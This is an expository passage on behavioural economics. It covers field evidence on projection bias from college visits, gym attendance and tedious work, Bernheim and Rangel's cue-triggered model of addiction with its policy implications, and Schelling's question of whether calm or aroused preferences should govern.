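Field results conflict most clearly in the college studies. In *Weather to go to college* (2010), Uri Simonsohn analysed the enrolment decisions of 1,284 prospective students who had visited a university known for strong academics and weak recreation. A one-standard-deviation increase in cloud cover on the day of the visit was associated with a 9-percentage-point increase in the probability of enrolling. Simonsohn proposed that clouds make studying more appealing, and that visitors projected this appeal onto their future years at the university.

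In *Clouds Make Nerds Look Good*, Simonsohn wrote that this result was "contrary to initial expectations" and that he had first explained it as a form of priming, in which clouds bring quiet activities such as reading to mind. Survey evidence he collected later supports a link between cloudy weather and the appeal of academic work. But he might also have found an explanation for the opposite result, so the finding needed a test on new data.

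In *"Feel" as a Determinant of College Choice*, Feldman, Hyman and McGann (2026) found the opposite in a much larger sample. They matched hourly weather records to 47,094 people who toured a highly selective college in the north-eastern United States between 2016 and 2024. Overall, 28.8% applied. Cloud reduced the application rate by 1.4 percentage points and rain or snow by 2.4 points, both compared with sunshine. Temperatures of 80°F (27°C) or more reduced it by 2.9 points compared with mild weather.

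The comparisons controlled for the time of day, the month and the academic term, so the results reflect weather that was unusual for the season and told visitors little about life at the college. The effects were similar among the 27,242 people who had registered at least ten days ahead, before forecasts become reliable, which suggests that they were not caused by keen applicants waiting for a fine day.

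The replication was not exact, because Simonsohn's visitors had already applied and were attending an optional interview, whereas Feldman and her co-authors studied people who had not yet applied. They suggest that Simonsohn's visitors may have been unusually studious. Still, if clouds make academic life more attractive, they should have had at least some of the same effect on people touring another highly selective college.

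The later study also found no detectable effect on enrolment. It estimated that bad weather lowered the share of visitors who enrolled by 0.3 percentage points, with a standard error of 0.2. Fewer than one in ten applicants enrolled, so the fall in applications should have reduced enrolment by only about 0.2 points, too little for the study to detect. The estimate therefore does not show that the effect on applications wore off, but it makes an effect on enrolment as large as 9 points look doubtful outside Simonsohn's sample.

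Mood is the simplest explanation for the newer result. In Times Higher Education's *Come rain or shine*, Hyman said that students rely partly on their impressions of the tour, which are worse if the students are "slightly miserable". Projection bias could also explain it, because a student who is too hot may underrate how pleasant the campus will be on cooler days. Researchers could try to separate the two by reminding some visitors of the weather before asking what they thought of the college. Visitors who had blamed the college for a mood caused by the rain might then correct their opinion. The reminder should not remove projection bias, because in that model people already know what state they are in. Neither theory explains why rain mainly put off Asian students and heat mainly put off Black and Hispanic students, while no kind of weather had a significant effect on white students.

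### Gym visits and social media

Projection bias also implies that people will fail to foresee their own habits. Acland and Levy (2014) tested this in *Naiveté, Projection Bias, and Habit Formation in Gym Attendance*, with a final sample of 111 students and staff at the University of California, Berkeley, who did not regularly use a gym. Everyone could earn $25 for a single visit, and 54 people could earn another $100 by going twice a week for the next four weeks. Of these, 43 did so.

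In the two months after the payments stopped, the group offered $100 made 0.188 more visits a week than the other group. Acland and Levy interpreted this difference as a habit. It was no longer significant after the winter break.

Participants had predicted their later attendance before and after the paid month. Both groups lowered their predictions the second time, but the group offered $100 lowered theirs by 0.421 fewer visits a week. Acland and Levy inferred that these people had not foreseen the habit and accounted for it only after forming it. In an earlier version of the paper, they calculated that the habit made a visit worth an extra $2.60, whereas participants had predicted only $0.16. This gives an α of 1 − 0.16/2.60 = 0.94, an almost complete failure to foresee the change.

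That estimate should not be used, because März's *Comment on "Naiveté, Projection Bias, and Habit Formation in Gym Attendance"* (2019) showed that Acland and Levy had misreported their statistical estimates and that the correct ones do not confirm any habit. The original result was already borderline, since 0.188 was just under twice its standard error of 0.095. If participants formed no habit, those who predicted none were right, and there was no error for α to measure. Other studies that paid people to exercise have also tended to find small lasting effects or none.

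Both groups also expected to go to the gym one or two more times a week than they did, a result that does not depend on the habit. Acland and Levy attribute this mainly to present bias that people don't know they have. They also mention that participants may have been enthusiastic at the start of term and projected that enthusiasm onto the following weeks, but they could not test this with their data.

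Social media provides better evidence that people overlook habits. Allcott, Gentzkow and Song (2022) ran randomised experiments in which they temporarily paid people to use social media less. The effect lasted after the payments ended, so social media use does seem to have been habit-forming, and further evidence suggested that people paid little attention to the habit. Participants also cut their use substantially when they could set limits on their future screen time, which suggests they knew they had some trouble with self-control. Allcott and his co-authors estimate that self-control problems account for 31% of social media use.

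### Tedious work

Either present bias or projection bias could explain why people do less work than they planned. To separate the two, an experimenter has to vary both how tired people are when they choose and how soon the work will begin.

In *An Experiment on Time Preference and Misprediction in Unpleasant Tasks* (Augenblick and Rabin, 2019), 100 participants decided over seven weeks how many transcription tasks to do at various wages, either immediately or on later dates. They chose 10–12% fewer tasks when the work was immediate than when it was for any future date. In the usual formula for present bias, this implies a β of 0.83.

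The evidence for projection bias was that participants wanted to do 4–12% fewer tasks when they chose after completing some work than when they chose before it. Tiredness is a good reason to do less work now, but not on a date weeks away. Learning is a less convincing explanation here than it is for a sunny test drive, because after a few sessions participants knew well how dull the work was.

Augenblick and Rabin also compared participants' predictions with their later choices, and estimated that they understood only 9–18% of their present bias. This figure may depend on the method. In a newer online experiment, Cerrone (2026) found that participants chose 14% fewer tasks and had predicted 10% fewer, which suggests much greater self-knowledge. Cerrone argues that earlier estimates could be wrong because they assumed that people understand their present bias equally well for money and for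 effort. This criticism is about awareness of present bias, so the comparison between tired and fresh participants still stands.

Tiredness also affects predictions about other people. In *Failures in Forecasting*, Bushong and Gagnon-Bartsch (2023) gave some workers more of a tedious task than others, then asked them all how much more they were willing to do. A separate group, who also worked on the task, guessed the workers' answers. Their guesses shifted towards their own current tastes, even when the workers were obviously in a different state. Attention to a product's features might explain why weather affects shoppers, but this experiment didn't involve a product.

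### How large the bias is, and whether experience reduces it

Without the gym study, the main field estimate of α is the 0.5 from catalogue orders, which is close to the values of about 0.3 to 0.5 from the snack and mug experiments. The agreement is encouraging, but the snack and mug estimates were rough. The catalogue estimate could also be too high, because some of the returns attributed to projection bias may have come from half-interested customers.

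The measured changes in behaviour are mostly below 10%, which is compatible with a forecasting error as large as an α of 0.5 because the bias changes a decision only when the person is close to indifferent. Most people who order a coat on a freezing day would also have ordered it on a mild one, and most people who don't want a coat won't buy one in any weather. When someone is close to indifferent, the wrong choice usually does little harm. It can do much more when one decision leads to others, as when a student drops a suitable college from the list because of a wet afternoon.

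Experience does not seem to remove the bias. Adults who buy coats and cars have lived through many changes of season, yet the weather still affects what they buy. People who use social media every day have had plenty of opportunity to notice how habits form, but Allcott and colleagues found that they took little account of habit formation.

Familiarity with a visceral state may reduce projection bias. In the college study, tours in temperatures below 40°F (4°C) reduced applications by 4.1 percentage points among students from warmer states and by only 0.3 points among those from colder states. Students who had lived through cold winters may have known that a cold day is bearable. But the difference between the groups could be due to chance (p = 0.128), and hot weather reduced applications about equally in both groups.

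At the gym, both groups' predictions became more accurate after a month. Participants overestimated their later attendance by a factor of 2.5 to 5.5 before the paid month and 2 to 4 after it. They may have learned something about themselves, or only discovered how busy the term would be. A better test could use a retailer's records to track customers who had returned a coat they ordered on a cold day. If experience reduces projection bias, the next cold day should have less effect on what they order.

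## How cues trigger drug use in Bernheim and Rangel's model

In the projection-bias model, people make bad choices because they mispredict their future preferences. Many people with an addiction seem instead to know from long experience that they will crave the drug and regret taking it, yet they take it anyway. Bernheim and Rangel (2004), in *Addiction and Cue-Triggered Decision Processes*, model such people using three premises: addicts often use drugs by mistake; past use makes people more sensitive to cues, such as a smell or a familiar bar, that trigger this mistaken use; and users understand their weakness and try to manage it.

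Bernheim and Rangel (2002) collected evidence for each premise in an earlier version, *Addiction and Cue-Conditioned Cognitive Processes*. In 2000, 70% of current smokers in the United States said they wanted to quit completely, and 41% stopped for at least a day while trying to, but only 4.7% lasted more than three months. American soldiers who were addicted to heroin or opium at the end of the Vietnam War relapsed much less often than other young male addicts, perhaps because they met fewer familiar cues at home. To manage the weakness, some drinkers take disulfiram, which makes them ill if they drink alcohol. Others attend Alcoholics Anonymous for years after their last drink, although they learn nothing new at the meetings.

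The evidence that users manage their addiction is the most direct. Smokers who fail to quit may have made a mistake, or they may have found quitting harder than it was worth. The veterans had also left behind a war and a cheap supply of heroin.

### Wanting a drug and liking it

Drugs from alcohol to cocaine act strongly on the mesolimbic dopamine system, a set of brain pathways that helps regulate basic behaviour such as eating. In an experiment by Olds and Milner, rats could press a lever to stimulate this system electrically. They pressed it thousands of times an hour, ignored food, water and mates, and endured painful shocks to reach it. Researchers at first took this to mean that the stimulation was intensely pleasurable, and that addicts likewise take drugs for pleasure.

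Later findings cast doubt on the link between dopamine and pleasure. Unpleasant events also trigger dopamine release. When an animal learns that a signal predicts a reward, dopamine surges at the signal rather than while the animal consumes the reward. Brain scans of addicts showed that the dopamine system stayed active long after the high had passed. After researchers used a toxin to impair rats' dopamine signalling, the rats still reacted normally to sweet and bitter tastes.

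The neuroscientists Terry Robinson and Kent Berridge distinguish liking a drug, which is the pleasure of taking it, from wanting it, which is the motivation to take it. In their theory, repeated use sensitises the brain systems responsible for wanting but not those responsible for liking, so a long-term user may want the drug more and more without enjoying it any more.

Robinson and Berridge, who originated this theory, still defended it in a 2025 review, *The Incentive-Sensitization Theory of Addiction 30 Years On*, but they are not neutral judges of it. Some researchers instead explain addiction by habit or by weakened control in the prefrontal cortex, and others doubt that craving is central to addiction or that drug use is ever truly compulsive.

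Bernheim and Rangel go further than the brain research in two ways. First, they equate liking with a person's real preferences, so they count drug use driven by wanting alone as a mistake. Experiments on dopamine cannot establish this, because people have reasons for their choices besides pleasure. Second, they assume that a cue can make drug use automatic, but a person can want something intensely and still turn it down. Research on habit supports this second assumption better than the brain research does. Bernheim and Rangel quote the psychologist Stephen Tiffany, who concluded that practised drug users can begin and finish taking a drug without intending to.

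They also changed their account of what goes wrong in the brain. In the 2002 paper, a cue narrows attention to the drug and the high, so the person fails to consider other options and consequences. In the 2004 paper, the fault is in how the brain forecasts near-term pleasure, according to the outline *Bernheim and Rangel (2004) on Cues and Addiction* (2015). The brain learns from repeated association that a cue predicts a reward, and drugs disrupt this learning and make the forecast too high. The behaviour in the model is the same under either account.

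### How the model works

The model divides life into periods, which we can think of as weeks. The person starts each week in an addictive state s, a number that summarises past use. Someone who has never used the drug is in state 0. A week of use moves the person up one state, to a maximum of S. A week without it moves them down one, but nobody who has used the drug can return to state 0.

The person begins the week in the cold mode, weighing every option correctly, and chooses among three ways of spending it. Exposure (E) means ordinary social life, including parties where the drug is available. Avoidance (A), such as staying at home with a book or going to an Alcoholics Anonymous meeting, is less enjoyable but brings fewer cues. Rehabilitation (R) means a stay in a clinic, which costs money and is usually the least enjoyable choice but makes the drug unavailable for the week. An earlier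 draft, *Addiction, Cognition, and the Visceral Brain* (Bernheim and Rangel 2002), had no separate choice between exposure and avoidance, so it could not represent someone who stays sober by skipping a party.

Chance then determines which cues the person meets. With probability p, the cues trigger the hot mode, and the person uses the drug regardless of what they had planned. Otherwise the person remains in the cold mode and follows the plan. The probability is higher under exposure than under avoidance. It is zero for someone who has never used the drug, and it never falls as the addictive state rises.

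When a cue puts a drug user into the hot mode in this model, the user no longer compares the drug's benefit with its cost. The benefit is the same as in the cold mode. Hunger, by contrast, makes cake more valuable to the diner, so the diner may be right to order it. Bernheim and Rangel accept that real cravings probably change people's tastes as well, but they leave this out so that they can study the mistake by itself.

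The 2002 paper gives the value of each plan as the week's payoff plus the discounted value of the state in which the person will start the next week:

Plan to use: uᵃ + bᵃ + δV(s+1)

Plan to abstain: uᵃ + pᵃbᵃ + δ[(1 − pᵃ)V(s−1) + pᵃV(s+1)]

Enter rehabilitation: uᴿ − c + δV(s−1)

The superscript a stands for exposure or avoidance. The payoff from a week without the drug is u, the immediate benefit of using it is b, and the cost of rehabilitation is c. V(s) is the value of the person's future from state s onwards, and δ is the ordinary discount factor. The person chooses the plan with the highest total. The second line contains pᵃ twice because someone who plans to abstain still has probability pᵃ of using the drug, in which case they get the benefit b and move up a state.

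In 2004, Bernheim and Rangel combined the three lines into one:

V(s) = max { uᵃ + σbᵃ + δ[(1 − σ)V(s−1) + σV(s+1)] }

Here the plan a can also be rehabilitation, and σ, the probability of using the drug, is 1 for a person who plans to use, p for one who plans to abstain and 0 for one in rehabilitation. The payoff uᴿ now includes the cost of treatment. The larger changes concerned policy.

### A worked example

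Suppose a week of exposure is worth 10, a week of avoidance 9 and a week of rehabilitation 7 after its cost. Using the drug adds 2. The chance of entering the hot mode is 0.5 under exposure and 0.2 under avoidance, and δ is 0.9.

The future cost of using now is ΔV = V(s−1) − V(s+1), the difference between starting next week one state lower and one state higher. A full solution would calculate ΔV from the whole sequence of later choices, but here we take it as given. Every plan's total includes 0.9 × V(s−1), so we can leave that out and compare what remains:

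| Future cost of use (ΔV) | Use: 12 − 0.9ΔV | Go to the party, meaning to abstain: 11 − 0.45ΔV | Avoid cues: 9.4 − 0.18ΔV | Rehabilitation: 7 | Best plan |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 11.1 | 10.55 | 9.22 | 7 | Use |
| 4 | 8.4 | 9.2 | 8.68 | 7 | Party |
| 10 | 3 | 6.5 | 7.6 | 7 | Avoid |
| 15 | −1.5 | 4.25 | 6.7 | 7 | Rehabilitation |

The person uses the drug on purpose if ΔV is below about 2.2. They go to the party intending to abstain if it is between 2.2 and 5.9, avoid cues if it is between 5.9 and 13.3, and enter rehabilitation if it is above 13.3.

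Going to the party with an even chance of lapsing is a sensible gamble when ΔV is 4, even though it may look like weak resolve. The net loss from a lapse is then 0.9 × 4 − 2 = 1.6, which is too small to justify staying at home every week. When ΔV is 10, the net loss rises to 7 and staying at home is worthwhile.

The person who avoids cues still uses the drug one week in five. Someone with the same tastes who never entered the hot mode could go to the party, abstain and get 10, whereas the person in the table gets 7.6. Lapses account for 1.4 of the difference (0.2 × 7). The remaining 1 is the enjoyment the person gives up by staying at home, even in weeks without a lapse.

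### Relapse and resignation

Relapse is inevitable in the model because, once a person has used the drug, the chance of entering the hot mode outside a clinic never falls to zero. If that chance stays at 0.2 a week, a person who always avoids cues has an 11% chance of getting through ten weeks without using. Rehabilitation guarantees one week without drug use but doesn't change the cues a person meets after leaving.

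Success at abstaining also makes people less careful. In one of Bernheim and Rangel's examples, the harm from a drug grows faster as addiction deepens. Higher-numbered states represent deeper addiction. The person uses the drug on purpose in states 0 and 1, goes to parties intending to abstain in states 2 to 4, avoids cues in states 5 and 6, and enters rehabilitation in states 7 and 8. If cues never triggered use, they would alternate between using in state 1 and abstaining in state 2. A run of cues that trigger use can carry them up to state 7 and into rehabilitation. They leave determined to avoid cues, but if they succeed, they move down to states where another dose seems less dangerous, and they start going to parties again.

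If the benefit of the drug falls sharply at high levels of addiction, the person may check into a clinic while fully intending to use again afterwards, because a break restores the high. Bernheim and Rangel report that some serious heroin users do this.

Bernheim and Rangel also describe resignation, in which users stop trying to abstain. Once a person has lost their job, friends and health, another dose may do little further damage. In the worked example, ΔV might rise to 10 as the addiction develops and then fall to 2. At that point the person would stop avoiding cues and use on purpose. They would be worse off than at any earlier stage, but using would be the best choice still open to them. In the model, this use is not a mistake, even if earlier mistakes led to it.

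If cues trigger the hot mode more easily in every state, new users become less willing to start, because they foresee what may follow. Heavy users become more likely to resign themselves to using, because trying to abstain is less likely to work. Bose and Makris (2010), in *Compulsive and Addictive Consumption and the Value of Information*, suggest the opposite may happen. In their model, people do not know how addictive a drug is and find out by using it. A more addictive drug may then be more popular with beginners and less popular with experienced users, who have learned to cut down to prevent future cravings. Researchers could test the two predictions against each other if they could measure how addictive each drug is independently of how much people use it.

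### What follows for drug policy

Making treatment cheaper for severe addiction can increase drug use among people in the early stages. Suppose someone with a mild habit has a ΔV of 2.5 and so goes to parties meaning to abstain. If a government then subsidises clinics for heavy users, becoming more addicted is less frightening, so ΔV falls, perhaps to 2. The person now uses on purpose, and their chance of using in a given week rises from 50% to 100%. They are still better off if someone else pays for the subsidy, because they keep all their old options and treatment is now cheaper. Bernheim and Rangel see the effect on early use as an argument for intervening early. If late treatment is less attractive, some people will seek help sooner.

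Whether a subsidy for treatment helps depends on who pays for it. In 2002, Bernheim and Rangel assumed that the government would recover the money in the same period from people in the same addictive state. They proved that such a subsidy could not help, because people choose treatment in the cold mode, where they make no mistakes. In 2004, they allowed the cost to fall on everyone of the same age and found that a small subsidy would help under plausible conditions, for instance if treatment costs more than the drug. The subsidy then works as insurance, moving money to people when the cost of treatment leaves them poorest.

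Taxing the drug to correct mistakes has a similar weakness. The tax discourages deliberate use but does not affect use in the hot mode. Suppose the government charges $10 per dose and returns the average revenue to people in the same state. Someone who avoids cues and lapses one week in five pays $10 in those weeks and receives $2 every week. They are $8 poorer in the weeks they lapse and $2 richer in the others, but they use the drug as often as before.

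The 2004 results on taxes also depend on insurance. If people are more likely to use the drug as they become more addicted and earn less, the best policy is a subsidy, because a tax would take money from them when they are poorest. If people become less likely to use the drug as addiction deepens, and the drug is cheap to produce, the best policy is a tax. These results leave out harm to other people, which is a separate reason to tax a drug.

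Making a drug illegal raises its price, which does not help anyone in the model. It also makes the drug harder to find, which hurts people who want to use it but helps those who would otherwise lapse. Criminalisation can therefore be better than doing nothing, especially if people who plan ahead can find a supplier and people acting on a sudden craving cannot. Bernheim and Rangel leave out black markets, corruption and the cost of enforcement, so their analysis is far from a complete case for prohibition.

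Bernheim and Rangel prefer a system in which licensed sellers supply the drug at cost and any customer can irrevocably give up the right to buy it in a chosen future period. People who expect to lapse could block their own purchases in advance, without taking access away from people who want to use the drug. If users could predict their wishes perfectly and had no other supplier, this system would eliminate every mistake. But an unforeseen bad mood could make someone regret giving up the right to buy, and a flourishing black market would defeat the system.

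Governments can also try to make the hot mode less likely, by restricting advertising or putting pictures of diseased lungs on cigarette packets. Smokers already know that smoking causes disease, but the pictures may remind them when a craving would otherwise keep them from thinking about it. In the model, making the hot mode less likely makes people better off but could increase drug use, because people who are less afraid of losing control have less reason to avoid starting.

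The welfare standard behind all these results is the total pleasure and pain a person experiences over time. Bernheim and Rangel acknowledge the controversial consequence that if someone in the cold mode would choose to use a drug every week, no policy can improve on leaving them alone. This holds even for soma, the drug in Aldous Huxley's *Brave New World* that keeps people blissfully happy whatever their circumstances.

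### Rival economic theories

Becker and Murphy (1988), in *A Theory of Rational Addiction*, argue that addicts, even severe ones, usually plan ahead and have stable preferences. In their model, past use builds up a stock of "consumption capital", which fades over time. For a harmful drug, a larger stock lowers a person's well-being but makes the next dose more valuable. They call a person potentially addicted to something if consuming more now leads that person to consume more later. By this definition, people can be addicted to jogging or religion as well as to heroin. Impatient people are more at risk from harmful drugs because they care less about the later damage.

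This can produce a tipping point. Suppose, using invented numbers, that half a smoker's stock fades each year and the year's smoking is then added to what is left. With a stock of 10, the smoker chooses to smoke 5 units, which exactly replaces what fades. Each additional unit of stock increases the amount smoked by 0.8. At a stock of 11, the smoker consumes 5.8 and ends the year with 5.5 + 5.8 = 11.3, so the habit grows. At a stock of 9, the smoker consumes 4.2, ends the year with 8.7, and gradually gives up smoking. A stressful year that pushed the stock from 9 to 11 could start an addiction that outlasted the stress. Becker and Murphy use tipping points to explain why few people smoke just a little, and they argue that people with strong addictions have to quit abruptly.

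Bernheim and Rangel object that heavy users often enjoy a drug less than they once did, which seems to conflict with the claim that past use makes the next dose more valuable. This objection is weaker than it looks, because the value of a dose is how much better using is than not using, and withdrawal makes not using worse. A heroin user who gets hardly any high may therefore still gain more from a dose than a beginner does.

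Bernheim and Rangel have a better argument about how users restrict themselves. Becker and Murphy's addict might enter a clinic to escape cravings, but would prefer one that supplied the drug on request, because an extra option can't harm someone who always chooses well. Such a person also wouldn't take disulfiram just to make drinking unpleasant. The basic projection-bias model also has trouble explaining these restrictions, because people who think their future choices will be right see no reason to limit them.

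The economist David Laibson proposed that cues change people's tastes. In his model, a cue makes a drug more valuable to someone who has often used it in the presence of that cue. In our example, it might raise the benefit of use from 2 to 10. If ΔV is 4, the future loss from using is only 3.6, so someone who has encountered the cue is right to use. Laibson's user would pay to avoid the cue but would want the drug to be available after encountering it, whereas Bernheim and Rangel's user would prefer it to be unavailable.

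Present bias provides another explanation of addiction. O'Donoghue and Rabin (2002), in *Addiction and Present-Biased Preferences*, studied how self-control problems, and people's awareness of them, might lead people into harmful addictions and keep them there. People who know they are present-biased have a reason to take disulfiram or enter a clinic, so present bias explains self-restriction as well as Bernheim and Rangel's theory does. But present bias applies to every immediate pleasure, so it needs a further assumption, such as consumption capital, to explain why people become addicted to heroin and not to water. Bernheim and Rangel add that a present-biased person approves of each choice while making it, whereas some addicts think they are making a mistake even as they take the drug.

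Their own model does not easily explain that experience either. Someone in the hot mode does not weigh the consequences, so it is unclear how they could recognise a mistake. Bernheim and Rangel suggest that the person may return to the cold mode immediately after taking the drug and regret it during the high. This does not fit the heroin user they cite, who knew he was heading for disaster while still rushing out to find a supply.

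### Money and automatic use

Drug users respond to prices, and there is evidence that they cut down in advance when they expect prices to rise. This planning fits Becker and Murphy's theory well, but it also fits the cue-triggered model, in which people in the cold mode respond to prices like other consumers. Sensitivity to money would count against the model only if it persisted after a cue had triggered the hot mode.

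Trials of contingency management come closer to testing this. In this treatment, a clinic rewards patients for drug-free urine samples, often with vouchers for goods. In *Incentives Improve Outcome in Outpatient Behavioral Treatment of Cocaine Dependence*, Higgins and colleagues (1994) randomly assigned 40 patients to the same behavioural treatment with or without vouchers. Over 24 weeks, those offered vouchers stayed off cocaine continuously for an average of 11.7 weeks, compared with 6.0 for the others.

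Vouchers might make such a difference by giving patients a reason to avoid cues earlier in the week, even if a craving patient always uses when the drug is available. In the worked example, suppose a clean week earns a reward worth 2. When ΔV is 4, going to the party is now worth 10.2 and avoiding cues is worth 10.28, so the person switches to avoidance and their chance of using falls from 50% to 20%. When ΔV is 10, the person avoids cues with or without the reward, so it has no effect on use. With a reward above 3, this person would enter rehabilitation, but no reward could reduce the 20% chance of using at home.

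The model can therefore explain why rewards work for patients who were careless about cues, but not for patients already doing all they could to avoid them. A clinic could test this by recording where patients spend their time as well as whether they use drugs. A more direct test would be to trigger a craving with a cue and only then offer money for abstaining.

Evidence suggests that money would often affect the choice even then. Even opioid patients who were craving put a limited price on an immediate extra dose, which implies that they would have given it up for a larger sum. However, these patients were in treatment, and their cravings may have been weaker than those that drive someone to a dealer. Drug use may be fully automatic in some extreme episodes, but it probably isn't in most cases.

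This also matters for the policy results. Bernheim and Rangel concede that taxes become more attractive if people in the hot mode respond to price. They conjecture that if the response were strong enough, a small tax would help, because preventing mistakes would do more good than slightly discouraging people who use on purpose. In 2004, they also assumed that having less money never makes a person more likely to enter the hot mode, so money could affect lapses, but once in the hot mode, the person uses the drug whatever it costs.

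### Whether users know their own weakness

In the cold mode, drug users in the model know exactly how likely they are to lapse. This is hard to reconcile with the empathy gap, since smokers who are not craving underestimate their later urges. In the worked example with ΔV set to 10, a person might think the chance of lapsing at a party is 0.3 when it is really 0.5. They expect the party to be worth 10 + 0.3 × 2 − 0.3 × 9 = 7.9, which is more than the 7.6 from staying at home, so they go, although the party is worth only 6.5.

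A user who doesn't understand their own weakness makes a mistake in the cold mode, where Bernheim and Rangel assume that people make none. A subsidy for avoiding cues could then do some good, and fewer people would use a system that let them block their own purchases. The assumption that users understand their weakness fits people who take disulfiram or attend meetings for years better than it fits someone trying heroin for the first time.

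### Whether choices can show a mistake

Even a complete record of what drug users do may not show that they are making mistakes. Economists have traditionally judged well-being from people's choices by assuming what Kőszegi and Rabin, in *Mistakes in Choice-Based Welfare Analysis*, call "100 percent rationality", which implies that people prefer whatever they choose. Bernheim and Rangel drop this assumption for the hot mode, so they need another way to tell which choices are mistakes.

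Bose and Makris point out that the hot mode looks very much like a state in which abstaining causes an extreme loss of well-being. Suppose a cue causes so much distress that abstaining while craving lowers well-being by 20. If ΔV is 15, using the drug brings a benefit of 2 and a future loss of 13.5, for a net loss of 11.5. This is smaller than the loss of 20 from abstaining, so the person uses every time a craving strikes. An observer would see the same behavior as in the hot mode, but this person is choosing the smaller loss.

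Decisions about rehabilitation might distinguish the two explanations. When ΔV is 15, Bernheim and Rangel's user enters a clinic, where a week is worth 7, because cravings are harmless if the drug is out of reach. If cravings instead cause distress, and occur one week in five even in the clinic, the distress lowers the average value of a week there by 4, to 3. The person would then do better to stay at home and avoid cues, which is worth 6.7. Bernheim and Rangel report that many addicts enter clinics expecting to crave the drug there, which is some evidence for the hot mode.

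But distress may depend on whether the drug is available. Resisting a drink on the table can be more miserable than wanting one in a locked ward. If the distress disappears when the drug is out of reach, the person gains as much from the clinic as Bernheim and Rangel's user does, and the two behave identically. To choose between the explanations, researchers would need evidence other than choices, such as how people feel when they abstain with and without the drug nearby.

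The answer also determines who counts as addicted. Bernheim and Rangel define addiction as repeated and unwanted consumption, which could include compulsive gambling and shopping but not a daily coffee habit that the drinker is happy with. If a heroin user takes the drug because abstaining really is that painful, the user wants it at that moment and so is not addicted by their definition.

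## Whether calm or aroused preferences should govern

If behaviour alone cannot show whether a choice made in a hot state was a mistake, we need a welfare standard, a rule about which choices or experiences count as evidence of what is good for a person. Loewenstein's theory, the projection-bias model and Bernheim and Rangel's model of addiction contain conflicting standards.

### Three verdicts on one slice of cake

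Suppose once more that the diner resolves at lunch to skip dessert and then orders cake at dinner.

Loewenstein judges the choice by what the diner thinks while ordering. A diner who orders the cake while believing it would be better not to has made a mistake, because the cake's actual value has risen above its desired value. Ordering it is not a mistake if the diner thinks it is worth having, even after resolving at lunch to skip it. The person's own assessment decides which preference should govern, and a good assessment takes hunger into account.

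In the projection-bias model, the diner's tastes at lunch and at dinner are equally real. The diner will eat the cake while hungry, so the hungry taste is the right measure of its value, and any error was in the prediction made at lunch. In this model, hungry people make mistakes only when they predict their tastes on other occasions, such as when they buy food to eat later.

In Bernheim and Rangel's model, a person has the same preferences in the hot and cold modes. The hot choice results from flawed thinking, so it carries no information about what is good for the person. By contrast, they read Loewenstein as saying that people in a hot state apply a "false" utility function. Bernheim and Rangel had drugs in mind, but if the smell of cake affected the diner as a cue affects an addict, their model would imply disregarding the order and keeping to the lunchtime plan.

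These verdicts are assumptions built into the models. Each could be right about a different kind of case, since hunger changes what food is worth to a person, and a practised drug user may sometimes act automatically. But when a patient changes her mind, her doctor still has to decide which kind of case it is.

The economist Thomas Schelling (1982), in *Ethics, Law, and the Exercise of Self-Command*, took the position of a bystander and considered what we should do when someone wants our help now in restraining them later, against their wishes at that time. He asked how we decide "which side we are on." Read's 2006 paper on the ethics of self-command has the same question as its title, *Which side are you on?*

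Schelling first set aside ordinary changes of mood. A traveller who expects to want a late film usually books a hotel room with a television, letting the later preference decide. Another traveller expects the same desire and, to keep himself from acting on it, asks for a room without a television, and may even pay extra to have the set disconnected. Schelling described this second traveller as two selves who take turns in command, although he claimed only that people act as if this were so.

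### The case for the calm state

Schelling's main example comes from an early sound film of *Moby Dick*. Captain Ahab has lost a leg to the whale, and the ship's blacksmith approaches with a red-hot iron to sear the stump. Ahab begs him not to, but three sailors hold him down and the blacksmith goes ahead. Schelling assumed his audience would think the men were right.

One reason to favor calm preferences is that calm people can attend to more of what is at stake. Schelling compares a sleepy person's preferences to a map that is partly in darkness, and an overexcited person's to a map so brightly lit in places that the rest is hard to see. His easiest case is someone freezing to death in the woods who is too drowsy to feel cold and asks to be left alone, a request nobody should obey. Ahab is a harder case. Until the iron touched him, he knew what would happen if the wound went untreated and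 pleaded in clear language, so his attention had not obviously failed.

Calm people also plan ahead. Schelling reports the philosopher Jon Elster's proposal that usually only one of a person's two selves arranges to restrain the other, and that this could show which self is authentic. Loewenstein's observation about alarm clocks is consistent with this view.

The economist Tyler Cowen argues in *Self-Constraint versus Self-Liberation* (1991) that impulsive selves can act strategically, as prudent ones do. He cites Robert Merton's study of radio appeals for war bonds during the Second World War, in which some listeners telephoned at once because they wanted to commit themselves before second thoughts could stop them. Cowen's other examples are mostly invented, such as a drinker who agrees to be on call at weekends so that he cannot go on a camping trip without alcohol, but Merton's callers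 are enough to show that enthusiastic people sometimes bind their calmer selves. Foresight is also a doubtful reason for letting one self's preferences govern, since people can plan carefully for something that is bad for them.

A better argument for favoring calm preferences is that hot states usually pass, and the person who lives with the consequences is calm most of the time. Schelling notes that when a friend asks us in advance to keep him from driving drunk, we feel obliged to the sober friend we will have to explain ourselves to the next day. This argument weakens when the hot state lasts or keeps returning. Schelling describes a patient who pleads every night to die and is relieved every midday that nobody took the plea seriously. Counting the hours spent in each state does not settle that conflict, because the verdict would flip if the pain spread from eight hours a day to sixteen,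 even though neither preference had changed.

People often endorse the calm choice afterwards. Ahab bears the sailors no grudge, and Schelling at first thought that in Ahab's place he would have thanked them. He later doubted that such thanks prove anything, because the grateful patient has his life and no longer faces the iron. Suppose the doctor now tells him that the other leg is infected and needs the same treatment. If the patient then wants to take back his thanks, for fear that the doctor will treat them as consent, he was partly thankful that the pain was over.

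Another reason to favour calm preferences is that other people can easily produce hot states for their own purposes. High-pressure salespeople do this. Similarly, Loewenstein describes lawyers who, when questioning a witness before a trial, ask about background while the witness is fresh and save the damaging questions until the witness is tired and wants the session to end. A choice engineered in this way is poor evidence of what is good for the chooser. However, this gives no reason to distrust the preferences of a woman in labour, since nobody caused her pain to influence her choice.

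Bystanders should also distrust their own sympathy for calm people. Schelling remarks that he writes about sleepers who refuse to get up "only when I am awake", so the self that would rather stay in bed has no say. Bystanders also have their own interest in other people controlling their tempers, going to work and not smoking nearby, so their apparent concern for a person's true wishes may be concern for their own comfort.

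### The case for the aroused state

Ahab, facing the iron, may have understood the stakes better than anyone else present. Schelling says he would want his own leg seared, but admits that he says so without fear because nobody is about to do it. If he did face the iron, he would plead as Ahab did, and the people holding him would discount his opinion. The evidence on empathy gaps in smokers and opioid patients suggests that a calm person who decides in advance how much pain to accept may likewise underestimate what the pain will be like.

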